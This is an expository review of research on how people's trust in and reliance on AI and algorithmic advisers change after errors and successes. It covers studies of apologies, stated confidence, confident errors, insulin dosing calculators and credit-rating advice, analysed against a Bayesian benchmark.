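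People who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge seemed to react more strongly to the error, by about 0.09 points of trust for each extra correct answer. This would be surprising, because they should know that a single loss is weak evidence against an adviser. But the analysis tested whether trust changed differently over the rounds for people with more financial knowledge, and did not check whether the difference was specific to people who had seen an error.

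Trust also recovered quickly. Among people who received no explanation for the error, it was 4.73 after the third round, slightly above its initial level of 4.55. The good advice after the error must therefore have raised trust by about 0.9 to 1.1 points, at least three times the gain from two rounds of good advice in the group that saw no error. Lee and Moray's equation for the pasteurisation plant implies a similarly quick recovery.

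### An error followed by an apology

A 2026 paper in *AI & Society* found a clearer difference between AI and human advisers, according to *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a summary by the software vendor OwnYourAI. In two experiments, participants estimated people's weight or scored their attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The adviser gave some accurate estimates, made a large error, and then either apologised in one of several ways or did nothing. The weight participants gave to advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and by 0.34 for the human expert. Participants' confidence in the advice showed no such difference.

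The extra fall of 0.11 combines the effect of the error with any effect of the apology, because the second measurement came after both. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore trust. If a human apology works better, the expert could have lost as much trust as the AI but regained some before the second measurement. Comparing only advisers that did not apologise would avoid this problem.

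The head start could also explain the difference. The tasks in the apology experiments closely resemble two of those used by Logg and colleagues, in which people initially gave the algorithm 0.12 to 0.15 more weight than human advice. If participants began with a similar preference and ended up giving both advisers about the same weight, losing the head start would by itself make the AI's weight fall by roughly 0.11 more than the human expert's. This explanation is less convincing if people give more weight to an expert than to the ordinary participants who gave the advice in the earlier tasks.

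People also reduced their reliance on the AI more in the objective task than in the subjective one, which fits the idea that people are harsher when they expect a machine to do well. But the same pattern would appear if they had relied on it more for judging weight in the first place. Reliance could fall by 0.45 only if people had first moved at least 45% of the way towards the advice, or if they later moved away from it.

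The contrast between reliance and confidence is perhaps the most useful result, because it fits the earlier suggestion that the same loss of trust affects reliance more when the adviser is a machine. However, OwnYourAI gives no standard errors for the two falls, so it is unclear how precisely the researchers measured the difference.

### Willingness to ask again

In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska (2026) asked whether people would return to an adviser after a bad outcome. Their 212 participants imagined buying airline tickets, buying a winter jacket and investing in shares, each time with advice from an AI algorithm or a human expert. Every scenario ended badly because the person had either followed wrong advice or ignored correct advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they would be to take the source's advice next time.

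| What happened | AI algorithm | Human expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | 1.86 | 2.04 | 0.18 (p = 0.188) |
| Ignored right advice | 3.56 | 3.95 | 0.39 (p = 0.007) |

The researchers had predicted that people would be less willing to return to the algorithm after following its wrong advice, but the data did not support this. The expert's advantage over the algorithm was smaller after wrong advice than after right advice, though not significantly so. The results look more like a general preference for experts than a particular intolerance of machine errors.

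A modest machine penalty remains possible. Based on the standard errors, the 95% interval for the gap after wrong advice runs from about 0.10 in the algorithm's favour to 0.46 in the expert's. Both ratings were also close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for the algorithm's to be lower.

The study can't show whether wrong advice lowers trust more than right advice raises it, because nobody rated the source before learning what had happened. Willingness was much lower after wrong advice than after right advice, but we can't tell how much of that gap was a fall and how much was a rise. As Stachowicz and Idzikowska acknowledge, the two situations also differed in whether the person had followed the advice. Yang and colleagues' memory test suggests that this matters, since bad advice lowered trust more when participants had followed it.

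People who followed wrong advice were, on average, slightly more disappointed when it came from the human expert (3.71) than from the algorithm (3.47), but the difference was not significant and the questions formed an unreliable scale. The perfect automation schema implies the opposite, that a machine's error should disappoint people more than a person's.

For advice about shares, participants were much more willing to return to the expert (3.32) than to the algorithm (2.69), averaged over right and wrong advice, whereas the South Korean investors had preferred the AI. People therefore don't always start out favoring algorithms for financial advice, and researchers need to measure this initial preference in each experiment.

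### When the person makes the mistake

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual roles in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* by having a human adviser make a mistake and an AI correct it. The 157 participants played students planning their courses. For some, the adviser failed to notice that they had picked an invalid course. Depending on the group, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, an AI found it when the adviser asked for a check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it automatically. All participants ended up with a valid schedule.

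The mistake lowered trust in the adviser even though it did no lasting harm. Without AI involvement, trust averaged 84.6 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 63.9 when there was one. When the adviser used the AI to check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. The AI's involvement made no significant difference to how much trust the adviser lost, although the drop was smaller with it. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

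Under the benchmark, expectations can change a lot when there is little prior evidence, and these people had only just met the adviser. A gap of about 20 points after one corrected mistake is therefore not necessarily an overreaction. If two people start with the same Beta belief and one sees a success while the other sees an error, their expectations end up 1/(n + 1) apart, whatever reliability they expected at first. If the ratings were percentages, a gap of 20.6 points would imply an n of about 4. For the financial advisers, converting the gap of 0.95 points to a share of the six-point range gives an n of about 5. Four or five observations is a plausible amount of prior evidence to have about a stranger.

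Correcting the human adviser's mistake did not detectably raise participants' trust in the AI, compared with having nothing to correct. In the paper's title, "asymmetric" refers to the human adviser losing trust while the AI gained none. These effects concern two different advisers, so they don't show that one error lowers trust in an adviser more than one success raises it. The AI never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged its errors more harshly than the human's.

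The task could explain both results. Checking a course against a set of rules is easy, so a competent adviser should rarely get it wrong, and almost any working software should get it right. As with the easy question in the earlier example of strong and weak advisers, a failure is therefore much stronger evidence about competence than a success. An AI that corrected an adviser on a difficult medical diagnosis might earn much more trust. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that participants saw the AI's contribution as following a procedure, not exercising judgement.

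### What the meta-analyses measure

Meta-analyses combine the results of many studies, but they may not settle whether people punish machines more than humans for errors. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, combines 440 effects from studies with 76,142 participants and finds an average d of −0.21. Here d is the difference between responses to AI and to humans, divided by the standard deviation, and a negative value means people respond less favourably to AI. If responses followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person's response to a human would be more favourable than another person's response to an AI about 56% of the time.

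That number measures a general preference for humans over AI, not a loss of trust after an error. Suppose a mistake lowers trust in an AI from 70 to 60, and the same mistake lowers trust in a human from 80 to 70. A study that recorded only the final ratings would find a preference for the human, although both lost ten points. If the AI had instead fallen from 80 to 60 and the human from 70 to 60, the study would find no preference, although the AI had lost twice as much trust.

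The effect also varies a lot between studies. In a new study it would probably fall between −1.20 and 0.78, so a strong preference for either AI or humans would not be surprising. The average effect was −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 when the human was not, which may partly explain why Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms over ordinary people. Aversion to AI has also weakened over time, from −0.42 in studies published between 2015 and 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. The most recent studies in the analysis date from 2023, so they are a poor guide to how people respond to current AI systems.

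Zehnle and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on characteristics of the AI, the task and the study, but none of their categories separates people who had seen the AI make an error from people who hadn't. The closest category is relative performance, where the average effect was −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when they performed equally well and −0.11 when the AI performed better. But an AI can perform worse on average without the participant seeing it make a mistake, and the statistical model in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues made many visible mistakes while outperforming people. The analysis also had no performance category for 275 of the 440 effects.

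*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), the 163-study analysis mentioned in connection with business school admissions, covers 442 effects from 82,078 participants. On average, people favored AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task as impersonal (d = 0.27), and were averse to it otherwise (d = −0.50).

An error could plausibly move someone from the first situation to the second by making the AI seem less capable than a person. But the difference of 0.77 between the two averages comes from comparing different kinds of decision, not the same users before and after a mistake, so it doesn't measure the effect of an error.

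This meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, has no estimate specific to observed errors either. Its supplement reports tests of whether the effect varied with the AI's physical form, the study's methods and quality, the sample, the publication and the country. The included articles contain the work of Dietvorst and colleagues and Prahl and Van Swol's experiment on operating rooms, but also studies of restaurant robots and computer-written news. The overall averages combine reactions to a known mistake with attitudes to machines that people had never seen fail.

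So neither meta-analysis can confirm or rule out a machine penalty. Researchers could estimate one by pooling only experiments that measured trust in both kinds of adviser before and after the same error, but few of these also measured how trust changed after a success.

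## An AI that states its confidence

When an AI system gives a confidence figure with each answer, the significance of an error depends on that figure. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence suggests that the figures are unreliable, while one given with 55% confidence is unsurprising, because a system with accurate figures would get about 45% of such answers wrong. Users therefore have to learn how to interpret the system's confidence as well as how often it is right.

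### Judging an AI by its confidence alone

In *Learning to Trust*, ZhaoBin Li and Mark Steyvers describe an experiment with 200 participants. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second. They then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most common, along with its confidence rounded to the nearest 10%, and judged whether the AI was correct. There were equal numbers of each colour, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information. Participants learned the answer immediately and earned one cent for each correct judgement.

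Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the AI. All four were right half the time but differed in how their confidence related to their accuracy. The typical confidence figures below come from the averages the researchers used to generate the AI's confidence levels.

| AI's confidence | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | Best rule for believing the AI | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
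|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

By the end, participants judged the overconfident and underconfident AIs as accurately as the standard one. The reversed AI was much harder to learn to judge. In the last twenty trials, 44% of its users were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 15% of users of the other versions.

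### Learning rates after errors and successes

In the delta rule, described earlier, the learning rate is the fraction of the way that a belief moves towards each outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one):

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

Suppose a user thinks an AI has an 80% chance of being right and has a learning rate of 0.1, so each outcome moves that belief a tenth of the way toward 0% or 100%. An error lowers the belief to 72% and a success raises it to 82%, so the fall is four times the rise, as it is under the Bayesian benchmark. If the user's learning rate after errors were 0.2, an error would lower the belief to 64%, and the fall would be eight times the rise. Comparing the learning rates after errors and after successes therefore shows how much of the asymmetry can't be explained by the user's expectations.

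Li and Steyvers used a version of this rule with two changing quantities:

log odds that the AI is right = baseline trust + sensitivity × log odds of its stated confidence

Baseline trust raises or lowers belief in the AI at every level of confidence, while sensitivity determines how much that belief depends on the AI's stated confidence. At the start, participants thought an AI stating 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time. After each trial, the model adjusts baseline trust by a learning rate times the surprise. It adjusts sensitivity the same way but also multiplies the change by the log odds of the stated confidence. Baseline trust and sensitivity each have separate learning rates for errors and correct answers.

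| AI | Baseline trust, after errors | Baseline trust, after correct answers | Sensitivity, after errors | Sensitivity, after correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Underconfident | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The rate for baseline trust is higher for errors with one of these two AIs and higher for correct answers with the other, which a general negativity bias can't explain. The rates were more equal for the standard and reversed AIs. Li and Steyvers attribute the switch to people giving more weight to the more informative outcome. For example, when the underconfident AI states 50% confidence and is right, the user learns that its figures are too low, but the user learns much less when it states 12% and is wrong.

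The overconfident AI's errors were informative mainly because its answers at 50% confidence were almost always wrong. Li and Steyvers describe these informative errors as confident mistakes, but only about 1.4% of the AI's wrong answers came with a displayed confidence of 80% or more. A participant who saw 25 errors therefore had about a 30% chance of seeing at least one at that level.

### Baseline trust is only part of trust

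The table below shows how one typical right or wrong answer would change a user's belief that the AI is right when it states a given confidence. The learning rates for baseline trust don't show the size of this whole change. The table applies the published averages to the first trial and assumes a starting sensitivity of 0.55, the middle of the reported range.

| AI | Stated confidence | Rise after a typical success | Fall after a typical error | Ratio |
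|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 50% | 1.0 points | 7.1 points | 7 |
| Overconfident | 88% | 4.3 points | 4.3 points | 1 |
| Underconfident | 12% | 4.4 points | 15.8 points | 3.6 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 4.1 points | 1.2 points | 0.3 |

An error by the underconfident AI has little effect on baseline trust, but it greatly lowers belief in the AI's low-confidence answers. A researcher could therefore find that errors matter more than successes, or the reverse, depending on which answers they asked about.

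The model's structure may also explain part of the difference between the learning rates. At 50% confidence, the log odds are zero, so an outcome can change only baseline trust, not sensitivity. The overconfident AI's errors and the underconfident AI's successes clustered around 50%, and these outcomes have the higher learning rates for baseline trust.

Participants' accuracy is evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Someone who always gave errors much more weight than successes should have had trouble learning to trust an underconfident AI more than its stated confidence suggested. But participants did as well with the underconfident AI as with the overconfident one.

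### Can fitted learning rates be taken at face value?

Fitted learning rates can differ between successes and errors even when people learn equally from both. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, show that this can happen when a model leaves out people's tendency to repeat their previous choice. They had 143 people learn which of two options paid better. The learning rate was higher after good outcomes in a simple model, but the difference disappeared once they accounted for repeated choices. They also reanalysed two earlier datasets for which other researchers had reported different rates, and confirmed the difference in only one.

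Li and Steyvers' model doesn't account for a habit of repeating responses, and they don't compare the model with another learning model. Such a habit would not obviously produce opposite patterns for the overconfident and underconfident AIs, but it could change the size of the difference.

The model also keeps each person's learning rates constant, which may be a problem. Harada (2020), in *Learning From Success or Failure?*, fitted two models to the choices of 113 students in a card game. Students seemed to learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones in the model with constant rates, but the difference disappeared in the model where rates could change with the size of recent surprises.

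Learning rates also vary between tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks. The average rate after good outcomes was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. The rate of 0.46 after the overconfident AI's errors is therefore unlikely to apply to someone using a chatbot at work.

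An average rate can also hide many unchanged beliefs, as it did in the data that Biswas and colleagues reanalysed. Li and Steyvers could not check for this directly, because they inferred participants' beliefs from whether they clicked "correct" or "wrong" instead of asking for them.

Even if people learn more from the more informative outcome, they may not learn at the best rates. In Harada's constant-rate model, students who learned more from good outcomes than from bad ones tended to earn less. In the dot experiment, the ideal sensitivity was 8, which is the two-unit gap between the average log odds for right and wrong answers divided by the variance of those log odds, 0.25. Participants reached only 2.7 to 2.9 with the standard, overconfident and underconfident AIs. Careless clicks may explain some of this shortfall, since the model treats every response as evidence of belief. But participants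 had room to improve, because an ideal observer would have been right 97% of the time.

### Five confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested errors that an AI made with high confidence. Participants saw 60 invented questions whose answers they couldn't look up, each with the AI's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement and then saw the result. Normally, the AI was right 70% of the time, and its confidence tended to be higher when it was right. For one group of 30 people, however, answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and came with at least 70% confidence.

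This group bet an average of about 5 cents and judged 78% of answers correctly. A control group of 39 people who saw no such errors bet an average of 7 cents and judged 89% correctly. Comparing each person's bets before and after the errors gave a drop of 1.4 cents.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident errors, with 27 to 39 people in each group.

| Confident errors | Estimated drop in bet | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
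|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | 0.5¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | 0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | 1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | 1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | 0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

The drop after a single error was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), although a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of 27 people. More than five errors did not lower bets any further.

After the AI made five errors, people's judgement eventually recovered almost completely, but their bets did not. They bet 1.5 cents less than the control group, which cost them about 1.2 cents per question on average, since 90% of judgements were correct. Even if they feared another bad run, they would have maximised their expected earnings by betting the full 10 cents whenever they thought their judgement was more likely right than wrong. This suggests they were miscalibrated, but the control group also bet too little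 by that standard.

Low bets suggest that participants doubted their ability to tell when the AI was right. The bets don't measure trust in the AI directly, because a participant who was certain that an answer was wrong could bet 10 cents on that.

Correct answers could also lower people's bets. Another 40 participants saw five right answers with confidence between 10% and 40%, and then bet less than the control group, though the effect was smaller than after confident errors. They went on to earn 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents in the group that saw five confident errors and 5.2 cents in the control group. An asymmetry ratio based only on right and wrong answers would miss this effect, because it counts every success as evidence in the AI's favor.

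The loss of confidence also spread between topics. When Dhuliawala and colleagues limited the confident errors to either maths or trivia questions, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected topic and by 0.53 cents on the other.

These lasting effects contrast with the dot experiment, where people learned successfully. The overconfident AI there misled them in the same way throughout, so what they learned from each error remained useful. In the betting game, people learned from the five confident errors to distrust high confidence just before it became reliable again. The dot experiment also had no bets, so participants who became more cautious but still answered correctly had no way to show it.

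### Errors that people recognise for themselves

In both experiments, participants learned immediately whether the AI was right, but users of real AI systems often don't. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a language model. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on a consistently helpful model 67% of the time and on a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fall after errors. It showed little sign of rising after successes, though it had less room to rise because it started high.

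Without feedback, users can react only to errors they notice. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on blatant mistakes, meaning those that even people with limited expertise can confidently recognise. Such mistakes reduced reliance on both a predictive model and a language model more than equally wrong answers that were harder to spot. People avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm, which counts against the idea that people penalise machines more than humans for errors.

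However, a less obvious error can still cause most of the drop in ratings that a blatant one causes. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that looked for people near railway tracks. Missing someone barely visible lowered ratings by about 30 points, and missing someone easy to see lowered them by about 12 points more.

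Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI's mistakes by what humans find easy. They asked participants how likely ChatGPT was to solve a hard maths problem, then showed them its result on another problem. By the paper's estimates, participants' belief that ChatGPT would solve the hard problem fell about 5 points more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose about 13 points more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. The same reasoning applies in the earlier example of strong and weak advisers.

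The inference misleads when the problems that are easy for humans are not the ones that are easy for the AI. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment, from August 2023, solved 82% of the problems, and its accuracy was unrelated to how hard people found them. A failure on an easy problem was therefore no better evidence of its overall ability than a failure on a hard one. That model is old, so its results are a poor guide to whether the problems people find hard are also hard for today's systems.

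Dreyfuss and Raux also tested the idea with a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers that were equally useless. In some, the chatbot had misunderstood the question in a way a person might, while others seemed bizarre. Trust fell 75% more after the bizarre answers, and 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% after the more reasonable errors. Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so parents put off by a bizarre answer may have given up a good source of advice.

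People don't always penalise an AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

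Bids fell with the number of errors, from 27 cents after one to 21 cents after five. That 6-cent drop is small compared with the 20-cent drop in expected value, from 45 cents for a 90% chance of winning 50 cents to 25 cents for a 50% chance. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so its record in the demonstration was only a partial guide to their own chances.

Judging an AI by human standards can also make people rely on it too much. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether a person or an AI should solve maths problems. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy ones and 23% on hard ones. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems. But after 60 rounds with feedback, 34% of participants who had worked with a humanlike AI chose it for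 both kinds. When the researchers presented the AI as a "black box" without a name or other human features, only 15% did.

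## Insulin doses and repeated use of an algorithm

Most experiments on trust after errors give people an adviser they have never used before and won't use again. People with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin, may take advice on insulin doses from the same algorithm several times a day for years. Too little leaves their blood glucose high and too much can make it dangerously low, so they have a strong reason to notice bad advice.

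In *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion*, a 2026 working paper, Wilson Lin, Song-Hee Kim and Jordan Tong used 221,000 insulin dosing decisions to test whether people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in themselves. They found that patients lost confidence in themselves faster, increasing their use of the algorithm after one of their own mistakes by more than they reduced it after one of the algorithm's. The abstract doesn't give the size of this difference, name the algorithm or define a mistake.

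### What patients choose between

The algorithm was probably a bolus calculator, a program in an insulin pump or phone app that suggests a dose for a meal. Lin mentions these calculators in a related request for patient data, *Drivers of Algorithm/Technology Use In Type 1 Diabetes Self-Management*. *ESCADA* (2021), a paper on personalised dosing, gives a typical formula:

dose = carbohydrate ÷ carbohydrate ratio + (current glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor

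The carbohydrate ratio is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor is how much one unit lowers blood glucose. Suppose a patient with a glucose level of 200 mg/dL and a target of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. If the ratio is 10 grams per unit and the correction factor is 40 mg/dL per unit, the calculator's suggested dose is 8 units, with 6 for the food and 2 for the high reading.

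The patient can accept the calculator's suggested dose, change it, or enter a number without using the calculator. In a poll question, T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation, treats the last two as departures from the suggested dose. Pumps and apps can log these choices. *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps*, a study of a diabetes app, includes 842 doses that could be compared with the calculator's suggestions. Users took the suggested dose 68% of the time, a lower one 12% and a higher one 20%.

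Such logs measure reliance rather than trust. In interviews for *Qualitative assessment of user experiences of a novel smart phone application*, four people described overriding their app's suggested dose for specific reasons, such as exercise or snacking, rather than out of distrust. Six said they trusted its calculations, though five liked to check them by hand.

### How a mistake shows up in the data

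A researcher can judge a dose by the patient's blood glucose over the next few hours. A reading below 70 mg/dL is usually too low, and one above 180 is usually too high. If glucose leaves this range, the researcher can count a mistake by the algorithm if the patient took the suggested dose, or by the patient if they chose a different one.

This rule will attribute some of the patient's mistakes to the algorithm. If the meal in the example actually contained 90 grams of carbohydrate, the patient needed 11 units, not 8, and the missing three units would leave glucose at about 240. The log would show a bad result from a suggested dose, although the calculator had worked correctly from the wrong carbohydrate count. In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients*, patients made significant errors in 56% of their carbohydrate estimates for cooked meals and 44% for uncooked ones.

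Patients who know they guessed the carbohydrates may blame themselves for a bad dose and keep using the calculator. Use could therefore fall only slightly after mistakes attributed to the algorithm, even if patients had no special tolerance for machine errors. Participants in the business school experiment couldn't blame themselves for the model's errors in this way, because they supplied none of its data.

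Other mistakes have little visible effect. Stanford Health Care lists a trial of an Omnipod pump system that adjusts insulin delivery automatically. When participants took 130% of the correct dose for a meal, the median time their blood glucose spent below 70 mg/dL afterwards was zero, the same as after a correct dose. When they missed the dose, their glucose was at or above 250 mg/dL for an average of 10.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% after a correct dose. With a pump like this, patients and researchers might not notice a moderately oversized dose.

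### The algorithm's errors against the patient's own

The size of each change depends heavily on the starting point used to measure it. A hypothetical patient who accepts 80% of the algorithm's suggestions at random, regardless of results, has an 80% chance of following it next time, even after overriding it. If a researcher compared each choice with the previous one, this patient's use of the algorithm would seem to rise from 0% to 80% after the patient's own mistakes, but fall only from 100% to 80% after the algorithm's. That would match the direction of the insulin result even though the patient never reacted to mistakes.

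A better analysis compares what patients do after bad and good results from the same source. The figures below are invented.

| Who chose the last dose | Use of algorithm after a good result | Use of algorithm after a bad result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 80% | 77% | −3 points |
| Patient | 60% | 66% | +6 points |

These patients react twice as strongly to their own mistakes as to the algorithm's. But the table doesn't show whether the algorithm's errors matter more than its successes. The three-point difference in the first row could come from a fall after errors, a rise after successes or some of each. Lin and colleagues don't test the basic asymmetry either, because they compare errors by one source with errors by another.

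The result is only indirect evidence about the machine penalty, because the algorithm was compared with the patient rather than with another human adviser. People tend to overrate their own judgement, which should make them more forgiving of their own mistakes, yet these patients reacted more strongly to their own mistakes than to the algorithm's. This counts against a large machine penalty in this setting, although patients might be harder on themselves than on a nurse who had suggested the same dose.

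A stronger reaction to one's own mistakes could also be rational. Patients presumably override the calculator when they think they know better, so a bad result should surprise them more. For example, a patient who overrides the calculator might expect their own dose to work 90% of the time and the calculator's to work 70% of the time, with each belief based on the equivalent of nine observations. Under the Bayesian benchmark, one mistake should lower the patient's expectation for their own dose by nine percentage points and for the calculator's dose by seven.

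Other research also suggests that seeing their own performance can make people more willing to use an algorithm. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a hiring experiment by Dargnies and colleagues (2024) with 754 managers, many of them overconfident. Giving managers feedback on how well they had hired raised the share who delegated to an algorithm from 34% to 50%. The feedback covered their overall performance, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a single mistake.

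### Selection and habit

Patients who still use a calculator may be unusually tolerant of its errors. The carbohydrate study included 20 people whose insulin pumps had a built-in calculator, and all had received instructions for using it. Only three always used it, nine used it occasionally and eight never did. Someone who gave up on the calculator years ago after a bad dose would add no algorithm errors to a later dataset. The reactions of those who kept using it may therefore be a poor guide to how a new user would respond.

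Selection can also distort the comparison between reactions to the patient's own mistakes and reactions to the algorithm's. Suppose two patients each take 1,000 doses, and one overrides the calculator 50 times while the other does so 500 times. If their own doses fail equally often, the second patient makes ten times as many mistakes and also has much more room to increase their use of the algorithm. An average over all doses would then largely compare how patients who often override the calculator react to their own errors with how patients who rarely override it react to the algorithm's. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the two reactions within each patient.

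The number of decisions is also a poor guide to the number of patients. The 25 participants in the trial *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* took about 6.4 doses a day with a standard calculator. At that rate, 95 people would take roughly 221,000 doses in a year.

The typical participant in that trial took 89% of doses exactly as the calculator recommended. Someone who accepts nearly every suggestion out of habit will probably accept the next one after a bad result too. Habit could therefore explain why any fall in use after the algorithm's mistakes is small. It could also explain why patients return to the calculator after overriding it, but not why they would do so more often after a bad result than after a good one.

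People can form such habits quickly. TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a summary from a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to let an algorithm pick lotteries for them. They tended to stick with their choice from round to round. After a lottery paid nothing, they were more likely to stop using the algorithm if it tried to infer their preferences, but not if it maximised the expected payoff. Perhaps the clearer rule made it easier to see a zero as bad luck.

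### One choice or many

Lin and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment comparing one-shot and repeated decisions to find out why their patients behaved differently from Dietvorst and colleagues' participants. Participants' reactions to mistakes favoured the human in one-shot decisions and the algorithm in repeated ones. Lin and colleagues conclude that performance feedback is not the fundamental cause of algorithm aversion and may increase people's use of an algorithm when they interact with it repeatedly.

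The decision in the business school experiment was "one-shot" because participants made it only once, even though they could see many errors. An insulin user, by contrast, can reject the calculator at lunch and return to it at dinner.

The same reaction to an error can look very different depending on whether people can return to the algorithm. Suppose someone avoids an algorithm for two rounds after each error and then goes back to it. If the algorithm is wrong one time in ten, they use it for an average of ten rounds before each two-round break, or 83% of the time. But if a researcher asked them to make one binding choice straight after an error, they would reject it for all the remaining rounds. Prahl's hospital experiment showed a similar lapse and recovery.

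When people choose repeatedly, they can also end up using the better forecaster more often even if they react equally to everyone's errors. For example, a person might switch between their own forecasts and the algorithm's after every mistake. If they are wrong three times in ten and the algorithm one time in ten, they will use the algorithm in 75% of rounds in the long run. High overall use therefore doesn't show that people forgive algorithms more easily, so researchers have to measure how people react to errors directly.

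Being able to return to an algorithm helps only if people can still learn about it after they stop following it. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a theoretical model in which a decision maker sees results only when they act. For example, a doctor learns whether a biopsy was needed only by performing it. The doctor may never discover how good the algorithm is and may keep overruling it indefinitely.

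Insulin users are in a better position, as long as they still look at the suggested dose. If the patient in the earlier example took 6 units instead of the suggested 8 and ended up at 200 mg/dL, they could work out that the two units they skipped would have brought them down to about 120.

Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) point out in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use* that most studies of algorithm use have been cross-sectional, capturing behaviour at one point in time. That may be too early for people to tell a good algorithm from a bad one. In a stock forecasting experiment reported in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao found that participants without a practice stage relied about equally on high- and low-performing algorithms when they were free to adjust the forecasts.

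Early reluctance to use an algorithm may also fade. *Till Tech Do Us Part* found that any initial aversion to algorithmic advisers disappeared quickly in a financial market experiment. The experiment tested whether people avoid expert advice because they fear betrayal, with the same monetary risks for human and algorithmic advisers. That fear led people to reject human experts' advice, which cost them 20% of their earnings.

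### Credit ratings over three sessions

Reliance on AI also grew with experience in experiments on corporate credit ratings. *The Confidence Equation*, a summary by the researchers from the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies that followed the same people over time. Participants made thirty decisions over three sessions. For each decision, they estimated a company's credit rating, saw an AI's advice and chose whether to adjust their estimate. One version of the AI relied only on data, while the other also learned from the user's patterns.

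Participants received feedback on their own accuracy and the AI's. Over the three sessions, their first estimates moved closer to the AI's, their accuracy improved and they relied more on its advice. Most still chose a final estimate between their first one and the AI's. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point. Participants who moved further towards the AI's estimate made smaller errors, so many would probably have benefited from relying on it more.

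Weight of advice can miss part of this change. Suppose the AI recommends a score of 80, and a participant moves from a first estimate of 60 to a final one of 66, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. In a later session, the AI recommends 80 for a similar company, and the participant moves from 74 to 75.8. The weight is still 0.3, although the final answer is now much closer to the AI's. The participant may have learned to rate companies more as the AI does, or feedback may have taught them to rate companies better, which would also bring them closer to an accurate AI.

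Participants received feedback on both forecasters, so it is also hard to tell why reliance rose. They might have been impressed by the AI's successes or, like the insulin patients, discouraged by their own mistakes. Reliance could also have risen even if they reacted strongly to the AI's errors, because many small gains in reliance can outweigh a few large losses.

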